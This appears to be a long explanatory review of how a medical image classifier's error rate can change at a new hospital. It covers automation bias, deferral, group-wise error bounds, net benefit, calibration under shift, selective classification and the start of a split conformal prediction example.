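*dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for detecting changes in data, warns that clinicians may unknowingly rely on degraded models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that developers have to re-examine whether earlier evidence still applies, even when the inputs look familiar. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) observes that regulators and professional bodies now expect developers to describe a system's uncertainty and deferral behaviour, but argues that research can't yet supply the probabilities these bodies are asking for.

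Current systems are often poor at recognising doubtful cases. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested language models on psychiatric cases that experts had judged to contain too little evidence for a diagnosis. Most models diagnosed over 60% of these cases, although their instructions allowed them to abstain. Mistral 3.1 24B diagnosed fewer of them, but it also declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the cases that did contain enough evidence.

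### Would the hospital notice?

Shift doesn't always raise the error rate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes this point, and Google's mammography program stayed accurate across five screening services. But the argument still holds as long as hospital B can't tell in advance whether its own shift is harmful.

Hospital B could instead switch the classifier on and watch what happens. This works if the errors quickly affect something that staff already count, as they did when recall rates jumped in Grampian. A change in the relation between images and diagnoses is harder to spot. When *Available Guardrails* (2026) introduced a mild change of this kind, its monitor had detected it only 11.3% of the time after 2,000 checks.

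Many hospitals may not have a mature system for monitoring AI models after deployment. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews of the field. The reviews consistently recommended such monitoring but contained little evidence from mature systems in routine care. There was also no settled view of how large a change should trigger action.

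### Do clinicians catch the errors?

Experiments suggest that doctors often fail to overrule a model's wrong outputs because of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement. An unnoticed rise in the model's error rate could therefore harm patients.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82% and 46% for very experienced ones.

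These differences are very large, but they probably overstate the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the system was simulated, so the study measured reactions to supposed AI advice, not to a real product. Also, nobody read the mammograms unaided, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping the readers.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared mammogram reading with and without AI. Ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also fixated on these images slightly less often.

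Wrong alarms had the opposite effect. On the 14 healthy cases the AI had flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. One possible reason is that the product gives each mark a suspicion score, and a low score may reassure readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case with marks scored at 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it for recall when reading alone, but only two did so with the AI. If this pattern holds elsewhere, an unnoticed rise in missed cases is more dangerous than an unnoticed rise in wrong alarms. However, the study was a small pilot, and missed cancers made up nearly a quarter of its cases, far more than in real screening.

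Some evidence suggests that experts can resist bad advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, some with false AI findings. On the scans with false findings, very experienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, both with and without the AI. Inexperienced readers did so in 19 readings without the AI but only 7 with it. However, these readings tested only false alarms, and in Taib and colleagues' study the damage came from the AI's misses.

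Teaching doctors about AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect them from its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course could consult ChatGPT about six invented patients. Those given suggestions with deliberate errors did significantly worse than those given error-free ones.

Warnings may help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases, three of which came with seriously flawed ChatGPT advice. One group also saw ChatGPT's overall benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Since it received both kinds of information together, the trial can't show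 which one helped.

### When an understated error does harm

These experiments make it possible to work out, at least roughly, when a wrong error rate leads to a wrong decision. Suppose that hospital B has 1,000 sick patients a year, and that its doctors read every X-ray with the classifier's output in view. When the classifier flags a sick patient, assume that it adds 0.08 correct diagnoses on average, because doctors alone would have missed 8 in 100 of these patients and now catch them. When it misses a sick patient, assume that it costs 0.32 correct diagnoses, which is the drop that Taib and colleagues measured on mammograms. Leave false alarms aside. If the classifier misses a share *m* of sick patients, the yearly change in correct diagnoses is

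$$1{,}000 \times [0.08(1-m) - 0.32m] = 80 - 400m$$

| True miss rate at B | Change in correct diagnoses per year |
|---|---|
| 10% | +40 |
| 15% | +20 |
| 20% | 0 |
| 30% | −40 |
| 40% | −80 |

Hospital A measured a miss rate of 10%. If the true rate at Hospital B is 15%, A's figure is too low, but installing the classifier is still the right decision. If the true rate is 30% and B installs the program because of A's figure, it will make 40 fewer diagnoses a year than it would without the program. An understated error rate changes the decision only when the break-even point, here 20%, lies between the stated rate and the true one.

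The break-even point depends heavily on how doctors use the program. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's output. If doctors did this perfectly and used the program only to add findings, its misses would do no harm and the 0.32 would become zero. Even a badly understated miss rate could not then make the program harmful, though false alarms still could.

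Caution also has drawbacks. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* argues for a duty to permit and invest in medical AI, but concedes that the duty exists only where the technology improves care. Hospital B can't tell whether a model improves care without knowing something about its error rate.

Suppose B could find out the classifier's miss rate by auditing it on local cases for three months before switching it on. If the miss rate is 10%, the delay forgoes about 10 correct diagnoses. If it is 30%, and nobody would otherwise have noticed for three years, the audit saves 120. If *p* is the probability that the rate is 30%, auditing first is better when 120*p* > 10(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 8%. But if staff would have noticed within three months without the audit, it would save only 10 diagnoses, and *p* would have to exceed 50%. The case for auditing first therefore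 depends largely on errors being hard to notice.

The claim that understating a classifier's error does more harm than overstating it is the weakest of the premises, because it isn't true everywhere. In a clinic with no one to read X-rays, a patient the classifier misses may be no worse off than before, and every sick patient it flags is a gain. Overstating the error there could keep the clinic from using a classifier that would save lives. The claim is most plausible where the classifier influences doctors who would have done well without it.

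A hospital can't insist on certainty. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, warn that optimistic deployment can be "costly or catastrophic", but they note that nobody can bound error under shift without making assumptions. A hospital can therefore reasonably demand only a bound whose assumptions it has some reason to believe.

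### Is deferring to a doctor safe?

The conclusion of the argument treats deferral as a safe fallback. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians and 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For the second part, the researchers randomly assigned them either to see all of the AI's predictions or to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. Because the researchers knew the true diagnoses, they could hide every wrong prediction, along with only a few correct ones. No real system could choose so well. On these hidden predictions, the results were:

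| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Among those who had used such tools before, the miss rate rose by 2 percentage points instead of 13, but the study was too small to test that difference properly. It also used written cases rather than live patients.

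A hospital that keeps a classifier running but has it defer on doubtful cases may therefore get worse results than if it switched the classifier off and relied on its doctors as usual.

It is fair to object to holding software to a standard of perfection, since ordinary performance isn't very good either, as the 62% shows, and nobody asks a newly hired doctor for an error bound. The classifier should be compared with the doctors hospital B already has, whose performance determines how much it helps or harms in the calculation above. But a widely sold program can repeat the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals, while a doctor's mistakes affect only one. Doctors also tend to ask for help with a case that looks strange, and Kompa and colleagues wanted software to do the same.

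### Error rates and patient outcomes

A low error rate doesn't guarantee that patients benefit. Pesapane gives the example of computer-aided detection, an earlier generation of mammography software. American regulators approved it, insurers paid for it and clinics adopted it widely. Years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. On this view, hospitals should ask for trials that measure patients' health, and worry less about error bounds.

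Unlike error bounds, trials can show how doctors respond to the software. The figures of 0.08 and 0.32 in the calculation describe that response, and no test of the classifier alone could reveal them. But a trial has the same weakness as hospital A's test, since it only shows what happened to patients at the hospitals that took part. If the classifier misses 10% of sick patients in the trial and 30% at hospital B, the trial's result may not hold at hospital B. A trial can also take years, and a software upgrade on a scanner, like the one in Grampian, can change the error rate at once.

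## What must an error guarantee say before a hospital can act on it?

Suppose the company selling the chest X-ray classifier tells hospital B that the classifier's error rate at new hospitals is 6%. This could be true even if the classifier misses most of B's sick patients. The figure may be an average over hospitals, it combines missed disease with false alarms, and it doesn't separate groups of patients.

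### An upper limit for this hospital

Suppose the company has a method for estimating the error rate at a new hospital and tests it at ten hospitals where it can count the errors. The estimate is three percentage points too high at five of them and three points too low at the other five. The mean error is zero, so the company could fairly call the method unbiased, but half of the hospitals that relied on it would have underestimated their error rate. A more precise method would shrink the shortfalls, but its estimate could still be too low at five hospitals out of ten.

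Hospital B needs an upper limit on the classifier's error rate among its own patients. Methods that produce such limits are naturally scored by coverage, the share of hospitals where the true error rate is at or below the stated bound. But if a method with 95% coverage fails mostly at small rural hospitals and B is one of them, the chance that B's bound is too low is well above 5%. If B instead computes a 95% bound from a random sample of its own patients, the 5% is the chance of drawing a sample that gives too low a bound, so it applies to B whatever kind of hospital B is.

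*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much averaging over hospitals can hide. The study predicted deaths in intensive care from 106,488 records at 82 hospitals. Its models produced prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels in place of a single label. The target coverage was 90%, meaning that 90% of patients' sets should contain their true outcome. One method used separate cut-offs for patients with and without a certain measurement on record. For one model, this brought coverage in the worse of the two groups 2.1 percentage points closer to 90% when patients from all the test hospitals were pooled, but only 0.7 points closer when the gap was computed within each hospital first. Most of the difference arose because, in pooled data, a shortfall at one hospital cancels an excess at another.

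### Missed disease and false alarms

The total error rate can fall while the classifier becomes much less useful. This happens in the earlier label-shift example, where only 1% of the adults screened at B are sick and the classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity as at A.

| Per 10,000 patients | Hospital A (10% sick) | Hospital B (1% sick) |
|---|---|---|
| Sick and flagged | 900 | 90 |
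| Sick and missed | 100 | 10 |
| Healthy and flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Total error rate | 5.5% | 5.05% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 15% |

At A, two in three flagged patients are sick. At B, fewer than one in six are, because B has far fewer sick patients and slightly more healthy ones who can be flagged by mistake. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) considers this share, the positive predictive value, more clinically relevant than sensitivity, because sensitivity describes patients who turn out to be sick, and nobody knows who they are when the flag appears.

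A program that never flagged anyone would have a total error rate of just 1% at B, five times better than the classifier's.

A bound on total error also does little to limit missed disease. Hospital A's exact bound was 6.1%. If 10% of patients are sick and every error is a missed illness, the classifier could miss 61% of sick patients and still meet this bound. At B, it could miss every sick patient with a total error rate of 5%. B should therefore ask for separate bounds on the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, and use its own prevalence to calculate the positive predictive value.

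### Every listed group at once

Statisticians call a guarantee marginal if it averages over all patients, and conditional if it holds within a particular group. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives the example of a method with a stated error rate of 5% that is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women. Hospital A's 6.1% is also a marginal guarantee.

A model's sensitivity can differ widely between age groups. Tuttle and colleagues reported results by age for version 2 of the Epic sepsis model. With the alert threshold at 25, sensitivity was 62% overall, 67% for patients over 69 and 35% for those under 34. The youngest group had only 54 sepsis cases, so the 35% is imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The AUROC, however, was higher for the youngest patients (0.87) than for the oldest (0.75), so the model ranked young patients well but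 gave too few of the septic ones a score above 25.

Coverage can differ as much between classes as between age groups. For one of You and colleagues' models, the prediction sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of patients, very close to the 90% target, but for only 16.1% of those who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so the sets could miss the true outcome for most of those patients and still reach nearly 90% coverage overall.

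It is also hard to predict which class a classifier will handle badly when it is used on data from a new source. Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, tested skin-image classifiers on images from new sources. In one test of an existing method, the sets of possible diagnoses included the correct one 96.4% of the time overall, but 77.0% of the time for actinic keratosis, a patch of sun-damaged skin that can become cancerous. The worst class varied with the classifier and the source of the images, and was not reliably the rarest one in the original data.

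Developers can set a separate cut-off for each class before moving a classifier to new data, but this works only sometimes. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) moved a classifier of everyday objects from clip art to photographs. Its prediction sets contained the correct class 98.1% of the time overall, but only 19.2% of the time in the worst of 65 classes. Separate cut-offs raised the worst class to 86.4%. When they tried the same remedy on recordings of human actions from a different collection, the worst class stayed at about zero.

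B therefore needs a bound for each group it cares about, and it needs all of them to hold together. Suppose that it lists ten groups and computes a 95% bound for each. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 50%. This follows from the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities:

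$$\Pr(F_1 \text{ or } F_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } F_k) \le \Pr(F_1) + \Pr(F_2) + \dots + \Pr(F_k)$$

The inequality holds however the failures are related, which matters because groups overlap (a patient can be both a woman and over 75). To keep the overall failure probability at 5%, B can allow each of the ten bounds a 0.5% chance of failing. With Hoeffding's formula, this widens each margin by only a third. Having fewer patients in each group than in the whole hospital widens the margins more. B must also write the list before it sees the results, for the same reason that hospital A had to fix its classifier before testing it.

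### Why not every individual patient?

A patient might reasonably want a guarantee for people exactly like them. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of all patients but for none of those under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients. Separate guarantees for each age band would solve that problem, but patients also differ in their symptoms, medical history and much else.

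As mentioned earlier, no useful method can give such a guarantee to every patient without assumptions about the data. Vovk's proof for classifiers goes roughly like this:

1. Take one patient's X-ray. No two X-rays are identical, so the hospital has no other case with exactly this image.
2. Imagine a second world that matches the real one except in a tiny region of images around this one, where every patient is sick. Past data from the two worlds would almost certainly look the same, because almost certainly no past image falls in that region.
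3. A method that is right at least 95% of the time for every patient in both worlds must therefore put "disease" in this patient's prediction set about 95% of the time.
4. The same argument works for "no disease". Both labels must therefore appear together at least 90% of the time, even if any radiologist would call the X-ray clear.

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved a similar limit for probabilities. Suppose that every patient has a 50% chance of disease. If no two patients are identical, even a million cases would look the same as if a random half of patients were certain to have the disease and the rest were certain not to. A 95% interval for one patient's probability has to allow for both possibilities. In this example, Barber's formula gives an average width of at least 95 percentage points, however many patients the hospital has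 tested.

Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker demand, that the guarantee hold in every possible group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to reduce the overall error rate from 5% to 0.5%. Even if all the errors then fell in one such group, its error rate would be no more than 5%. They proved that, without assumptions, no method can do essentially better than this when predicting a number, such as a change in blood pressure. But a guarantee is achievable for a modest list of groups named in advance.

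Further assumptions can make guarantees for individual patients possible. For example, if similar patients have similar risks, a patient's closest matches provide information about that patient's risk. The guarantee then depends on that assumption, and it isn't obvious which similarities between two X-rays matter for risk.

### Patients, images or alerts

An error rate can change a great deal depending on whether it is calculated per patient or per prediction. When Tuttle and colleagues counted predictions instead of patients, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to about 4%. The number of false alerts for each true one rose from about six to 24.

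The per-patient method makes the model look better partly because it relies on knowing when sepsis will begin. For patients who developed sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and discards earlier false alerts. For everyone else, it takes the highest score of the whole stay. Those stays had a median length of under five hours, compared with nearly seven days for patients who developed sepsis, which left less time for a false alert.

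Many hospitals let staff mute alerts temporarily. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They think early false alerts silenced later alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. They don't regard the per-prediction figures as definitive either, because those depend on how far ahead the model is meant to predict.

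An error guarantee should count errors in the unit that staff act on. For a sepsis model, that is probably the alert, with the hospital's muting rules applied. For hospital B, it is the patient, because counting images would give a patient with four X-rays four times the weight of a patient with one.

### How sure, on what assumptions, and how low

Prediction sets show why a guarantee needs a stated failure probability. With an error target of 10%, the standard method meets the target on average over the samples a hospital might use to set its cut-off. But each hospital draws only one sample, and about half would end up with an error rate above 10%. Vovk shows how to add a failure probability. With a sample of 1,000 cases, the error rate is at most 13.9% with 95% confidence.

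The acceptable failure probability depends on what happens if the bound is wrong. If doctors read every X-ray anyway, 5% may be acceptable. It is harder to defend if the program alone decides which X-rays no doctor will see. It is also harder to defend for a company that issues bounds to 200 hospitals, since about ten of those bounds could be too low. Cutting the failure probability from 5% to 0.1% widens Hoeffding's margin by only about half.

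B should also be able to check the assumptions. An auditor can verify that 500 patients were a random sample of B's and that two radiologists confirmed each diagnosis, but would need diagnoses from B to verify that a given image carries the same chance of disease there as at A. Suppose the company assumes this and derives a bound of 7% for B, but B's software counts a suspicion of pneumonia as a case, as Mount Sinai's did. The bound may then be far too low, and B couldn't tell from the images. Han and colleagues advise stating the assumed relation between the two settings first, and collecting labels from the target if the available data can't show whether that relation holds. An assumption can also stop being true later, such as after a scanner upgrade.

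A bound can meet all these conditions and still be useless. "The classifier misses at most 100% of sick patients" is always true, and statisticians call such a bound vacuous. Prediction sets can have the same problem. A method from You et al. raised set coverage from 16.1% to 90.8% for patients who died, but the sets for 63.7% of patients then contained both survival and death.

Whether a bound is low enough depends on the decision. In the earlier calculation for hospital B, the classifier did more harm than good if it missed over 20% of sick patients. A bound of 19% would justify using it, but a bound of 35% would not, even if the true miss rate were 10%.

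### A rule for hospital B

These requirements can be combined into a rule that B writes down before it tests anything:

A hospital can deploy the classifier if there is 95% confidence that it misses at most 20% of sick patients in every listed group simultaneously. Otherwise, the hospital can run it without showing clinicians the results, or defer to doctors.

In a silent run, the program processes real patients but the staff treating them don't see its output. Suppose that B lists five groups and then audits three months of patients, about 250 of whom are sick. Each group's bound gets a failure probability of 1%. The exact binomial bounds are:

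| Group | Sick patients | Missed | Observed miss rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 130 | 10 | 8% | 15% |
| Women | 120 | 11 | 9% | 17% |
| Aged 75 and over | 90 | 8 | 9% | 18% |
| Portable images | 80 | 11 | 14% | 25% |
| Under 40 | 20 | 1 | 5% | 29% |

B does not deploy the classifier, although every observed miss rate is below 20%. The classifier may well be worse on portable images. Patients under 40 have the lowest observed miss rate, but 20 cases are too few to rule out a rate of 29%. B can label more cases while running the classifier silently (a later section covers how many it would need).

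The table has no bound for patients aged 40 and over whose images come from fixed machines, since its row for men includes young men and men with portable images. To switch the program on only for that group, B would have to add the group to its list and test the program on new patients, because the first results suggested this choice.

The rule also needs a limit on false alarms, because a program that flagged every patient would miss nobody and pass. If each group also had a false-alarm bound, B would have to divide the 5% among ten bounds, which would make each one looser.

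### The case against a fixed limit

Van Calster and colleagues object to fixed limits of this kind. They write that requiring at least 90% sensitivity "seems reasonable at face value" but has no basis in decision theory. The value of a given sensitivity depends on how many false alarms come with it and how much harm they do.

They recommend a measure called net benefit, which subtracts false positives from true positives at an exchange rate that reflects this harm:

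$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here *n* is the number of patients and *t* is the probability of disease at which acting becomes worthwhile. If doctors would accept up to 19 needless follow-ups to find one sick patient, *t* is 1 in 20, or 5%, and each false positive counts one nineteenth as much as a true positive.

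At hospital B, the classifier finds 90 sick patients per 10,000 and raises 495 false alarms. If the follow-up is a CT scan and *t* is 5%, the net benefit is 90 − 495/19, or about 64 per 10,000 patients. If the follow-up is a biopsy, and doctors would accept only four needless biopsies for each sick patient found, *t* is 20%. The net benefit is then 90 − 495/4, or about −34, so B would do better to ignore the classifier. The miss rate is 10% in both cases, so a limit on missed disease would not distinguish the two cases. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, explains that net benefit is positive exactly when the positive predictive value is greater than *t*. B's positive predictive value is about 15%, which is above the *t* of 5% for the CT scan but below the *t* of 20% for the biopsy.

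A positive net benefit shows only that using the model is better than treating nobody, which may not be the realistic alternative. Van Calster and colleagues tested a model that helps surgeons choose between conservative and more extensive surgery for ovarian tumours. With *t* at 10%, it flagged 414 of 434 cancers, a sensitivity of 95%, and its net benefit was 0.44. But extensive surgery for all 894 women would have had a net benefit of 0.43, because almost half of them had cancer. Compared with that policy, the model would have spared 296 women needless extensive surgery but missed 20 cancers. At this exchange rate, sparing those 296 women counts as about 33 true positives.

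Hoessly argues that a hospital already using a model should compare the new one with it. B's 20% limit also depends on current care, because it came from assumptions about how B's doctors perform with and without the program. A clinic whose doctors miss 40% of cases might gain from a classifier that misses 25%, but a national limit of 20% would bar the clinic from using it.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can predict accurately after deployment and still harm patients, because its predictions can be self-fulfilling. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients whose predicted outcome is poor, those patients may do badly because they did not receive it, which makes the prediction look correct.

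These are good reasons not to copy a limit from one hospital to another, but they don't make bounds unnecessary. Net benefit, like the error rate, may be different at hospital B than at hospital A. It is also an average over patients, so it can hide poor results in one group. Clinicians also disagree about *t*. In discussions of the ovarian surgery decision, doctors in several countries gave values from 5% to 40%. Instead of copying a limit, B could set its own limits on missed disease and false alarms for each group, based on its prevalence, its doctors' current results and a range of values for *t*. It would then deploy the classifier only if the bounds met those limits across the whole range.

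## Can a classifier's own confidence show which cases it will get wrong?

Hospital B's rule limits how often the classifier may miss disease in each group of patients, but doctors can't use it to choose which X-rays to read twice. Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer. Trusting the confident answers and rechecking the rest works well for patients like hospital A's, but at hospital B the confident answers may be wrong far more often, with no change in the probabilities.

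### From scores to probabilities

A neural network computes a score for each class, which can be any number. A formula called softmax turns the scores *z* into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a classifier gives an X-ray a score of 2 for disease and 0 for no disease, softmax converts these scores to a probability of disease of e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. Softmax guarantees that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1, but not that they are correct. They are correct on average if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 88% of the images it gives an 88% chance of disease should show disease.

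Many networks are overconfident. The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* Developers divide all of the network's scores by the same number *T* before converting them to probabilities. They choose *T* so that the probabilities best fit the labels on held-out source images. With two classes and *T* = 2, a confidence of 88% becomes 73%. The classifier's answers don't change, because the same class still has the highest score.

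Researchers usually report the expected calibration error. They group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a network is 95% confident on 600 images and right on 90% of them, and 70% confident on another 400 and right on 60%. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 percentage points.

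A low calibration error doesn't make a classifier useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a program can be perfectly calibrated by predicting the average rate for every case. At hospital A, such a program would give every patient a 10% chance of disease.

### Why calibration at hospital A can fail at hospital B

Each kind of shift can break calibration. In the label-shift example, the share of sick patients falls from 10% at A to 1% at B, so the odds of disease fall from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11. The odds at every score fall by the same factor. Among images that the classifier scores at 90%, the odds of disease are 9:1 at A but 9:11 at B, so at B the classifier still outputs 90% when the actual chance of disease is 45%.

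Covariate shift can also make a classifier's stated probabilities wrong, even though the same image keeps the same chance of disease. For example, among images with a stated probability of 80%, 85% of those from fixed machines might show disease but only 60% of those from portable machines. If 20% of these images come from portable machines, as at A, the average is exactly 80%. If 60% do at B, the average is 70%, and the stated probability is too high because it was right only for A's mix of machines.

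Under concept shift, the chance of disease for a given image changes, and nothing in the image shows the change. Temperature scaling can't account for any of these changes, because developers choose *T* using A's labels.

Changing scanners can affect calibration while leaving the ranking of cases intact, as happened with the mammography software in Grampian. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers scanned the same tissue slides on different devices. The AUROC stayed largely stable, but calibration depended on the scanner, and larger models were not reliably more robust. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) adds that a fixed threshold then gives a different sensitivity on each scanner.

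### Tests of calibration under shift

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty under shift. In one test, they trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and distorted the test photographs in 80 ways, such as by blurring them. The calibration errors, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Median distortion | Upper quartile |
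|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 |

Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several separately trained networks, did best in most of the tests, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. Temperature scaling worked well for mild distortions but much less well for severe ones. On online ad-click data, it gave worse probabilities under shift than no correction.

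Confidence was less reliable for inputs that belonged to none of the known classes. Most methods gave confident answers when networks trained on handwritten digits received pictures of something else. In a test on DNA from known and unknown groups of bacteria, even the best method was right on less than 65% of the sequences it classified with at least 90% confidence.

Newer models are better calibrated, but the problem remains. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, including chest X-rays from different hospitals. Models adapted from foundation models, large networks first trained on broad collections of data, were consistently better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch. Ensembles also improved calibration under shift. Single models improved when some unrelated pictures of textures were added to the data used to set the temperature.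 But methods that improved calibration under shift often made it worse on source data, so a developer who looked only at source results might reject them.

Results on source data are also a poor guide to choosing a calibration method for shifted data. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) tested models that combine images and text, using eye photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. In 30 comparisons, they ranked seven calibration methods on source data and again on shifted data. The average correlation between the two rankings was about −0.06, and the source ranking did not carry over to a statistically significant degree in any comparison.

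The most encouraging results come from Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, who tested eight foundation models on tissue images from five hospitals that all used the same definition of a tumour. When Koyun moved a classifier from one hospital to another, a temperature chosen at the first made calibration worse at the second in only 16% of transfers. This rose to 61% when the task also changed, for instance from telling types of polyp apart to finding tumours in lymph nodes. After such a change, one model ranked cases no better than guessing, and its calibration error rose from 4 points at the source to 46.

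Few hospitals would knowingly use a polyp classifier to find tumours, so the 16% is the more relevant figure for hospital B. But it is probably optimistic, because Koyun selected the images so that half of those from each hospital showed tumours, which eliminated label shift.

### Letting the classifier abstain

If confidence at least ranks the cases correctly, a classifier can answer the cases where its confidence is above a threshold and leave the rest to a doctor. A higher threshold lowers the error among answered cases but also lowers the answer rate, the share of cases answered.

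Chow derived the best rule for this trade-off between errors and abstentions in 1970. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention a penalty of *c*, the classifier should answer only when its chance of error is below *c*. A hospital that considers a missed or false diagnosis five times as bad as an extra reading would set *c* to 0.2 and accept only answers with confidence above 80%. But the rule requires correct probabilities, and someone must decide the penalty for each outcome.

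Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, avoided both requirements. The user chooses an error limit and a failure probability δ, and the method looks for the threshold that answers the most cases within that limit:

1. Rank a set of labelled cases, which the network did not see in training, by the network's confidence.
2. Pick a threshold in the middle, count the errors among the cases above it, and compute the exact binomial bound on the error rate.
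3. If the bound is below the limit, lower the threshold so that the classifier answers more cases. Otherwise, raise it.
4. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time.

With 5,000 labelled cases, the search tries 13 thresholds. Each bound gets a failure probability of δ/13, so by the union bound the chance that any of them is too low is at most δ. On CIFAR-10, with δ at 0.1%, they got these results on separate test photographs:

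| Error limit | Answer rate | Error among answered cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| No abstention | 100% | 6.5% |

The bound holds even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated or rank the cases poorly, but a poor ranking makes the classifier abstain more often. The choice of score can also greatly affect the error rate at a given answer rate. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, answering the 60% of cases with the highest softmax probabilities gave an error rate of 10%. Another common score measures how much the output varies when parts of the network are randomly disabled. Using it to choose the same share of cases gave an error rate of over 20%.

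The proof assumes that the labelled and future cases come from the same distribution. If the classifier abstains on the tenth of images it marked as doubtful in the earlier example, it errs on 1.7% of the images it answers at A and 10% at B. With 5,000 test images and a threshold fixed in advance, A could have computed a 95% bound of about 2.0% on the error rate for answered cases. The true error rate at B would be five times that bound, even though the classifier would answer 90% of images at both sites.

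Abstaining also burdens patients. Beede and colleagues (2020) studied clinics in Thailand that used a Google program to check photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. In the first six months, the program rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs (21%) because it could not grade them reliably. Nurses often could not darken the room enough when taking the photographs, and some of the rejected ones looked readable to them. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long trip for someone with healthy eyes. The program rejected these photographs for poor quality rather than low confidence, but patients need the same referral in either case.

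### Split conformal prediction, step by step

A classifier can also respond to doubt by giving more than one label. Split conformal prediction produces such prediction sets with a guarantee on set coverage, the share of cases whose true label is in the set. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*. It needs labelled reference cases that developers did not use for training. A real application would use hundreds, but nine are enough to show how it works with a target of 80%:

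1. For each reference case, subtract from 1 the probability that the network gave to the true label. A high score means that the true label surprised the network. Suppose the nine scores, in order, are 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.85.
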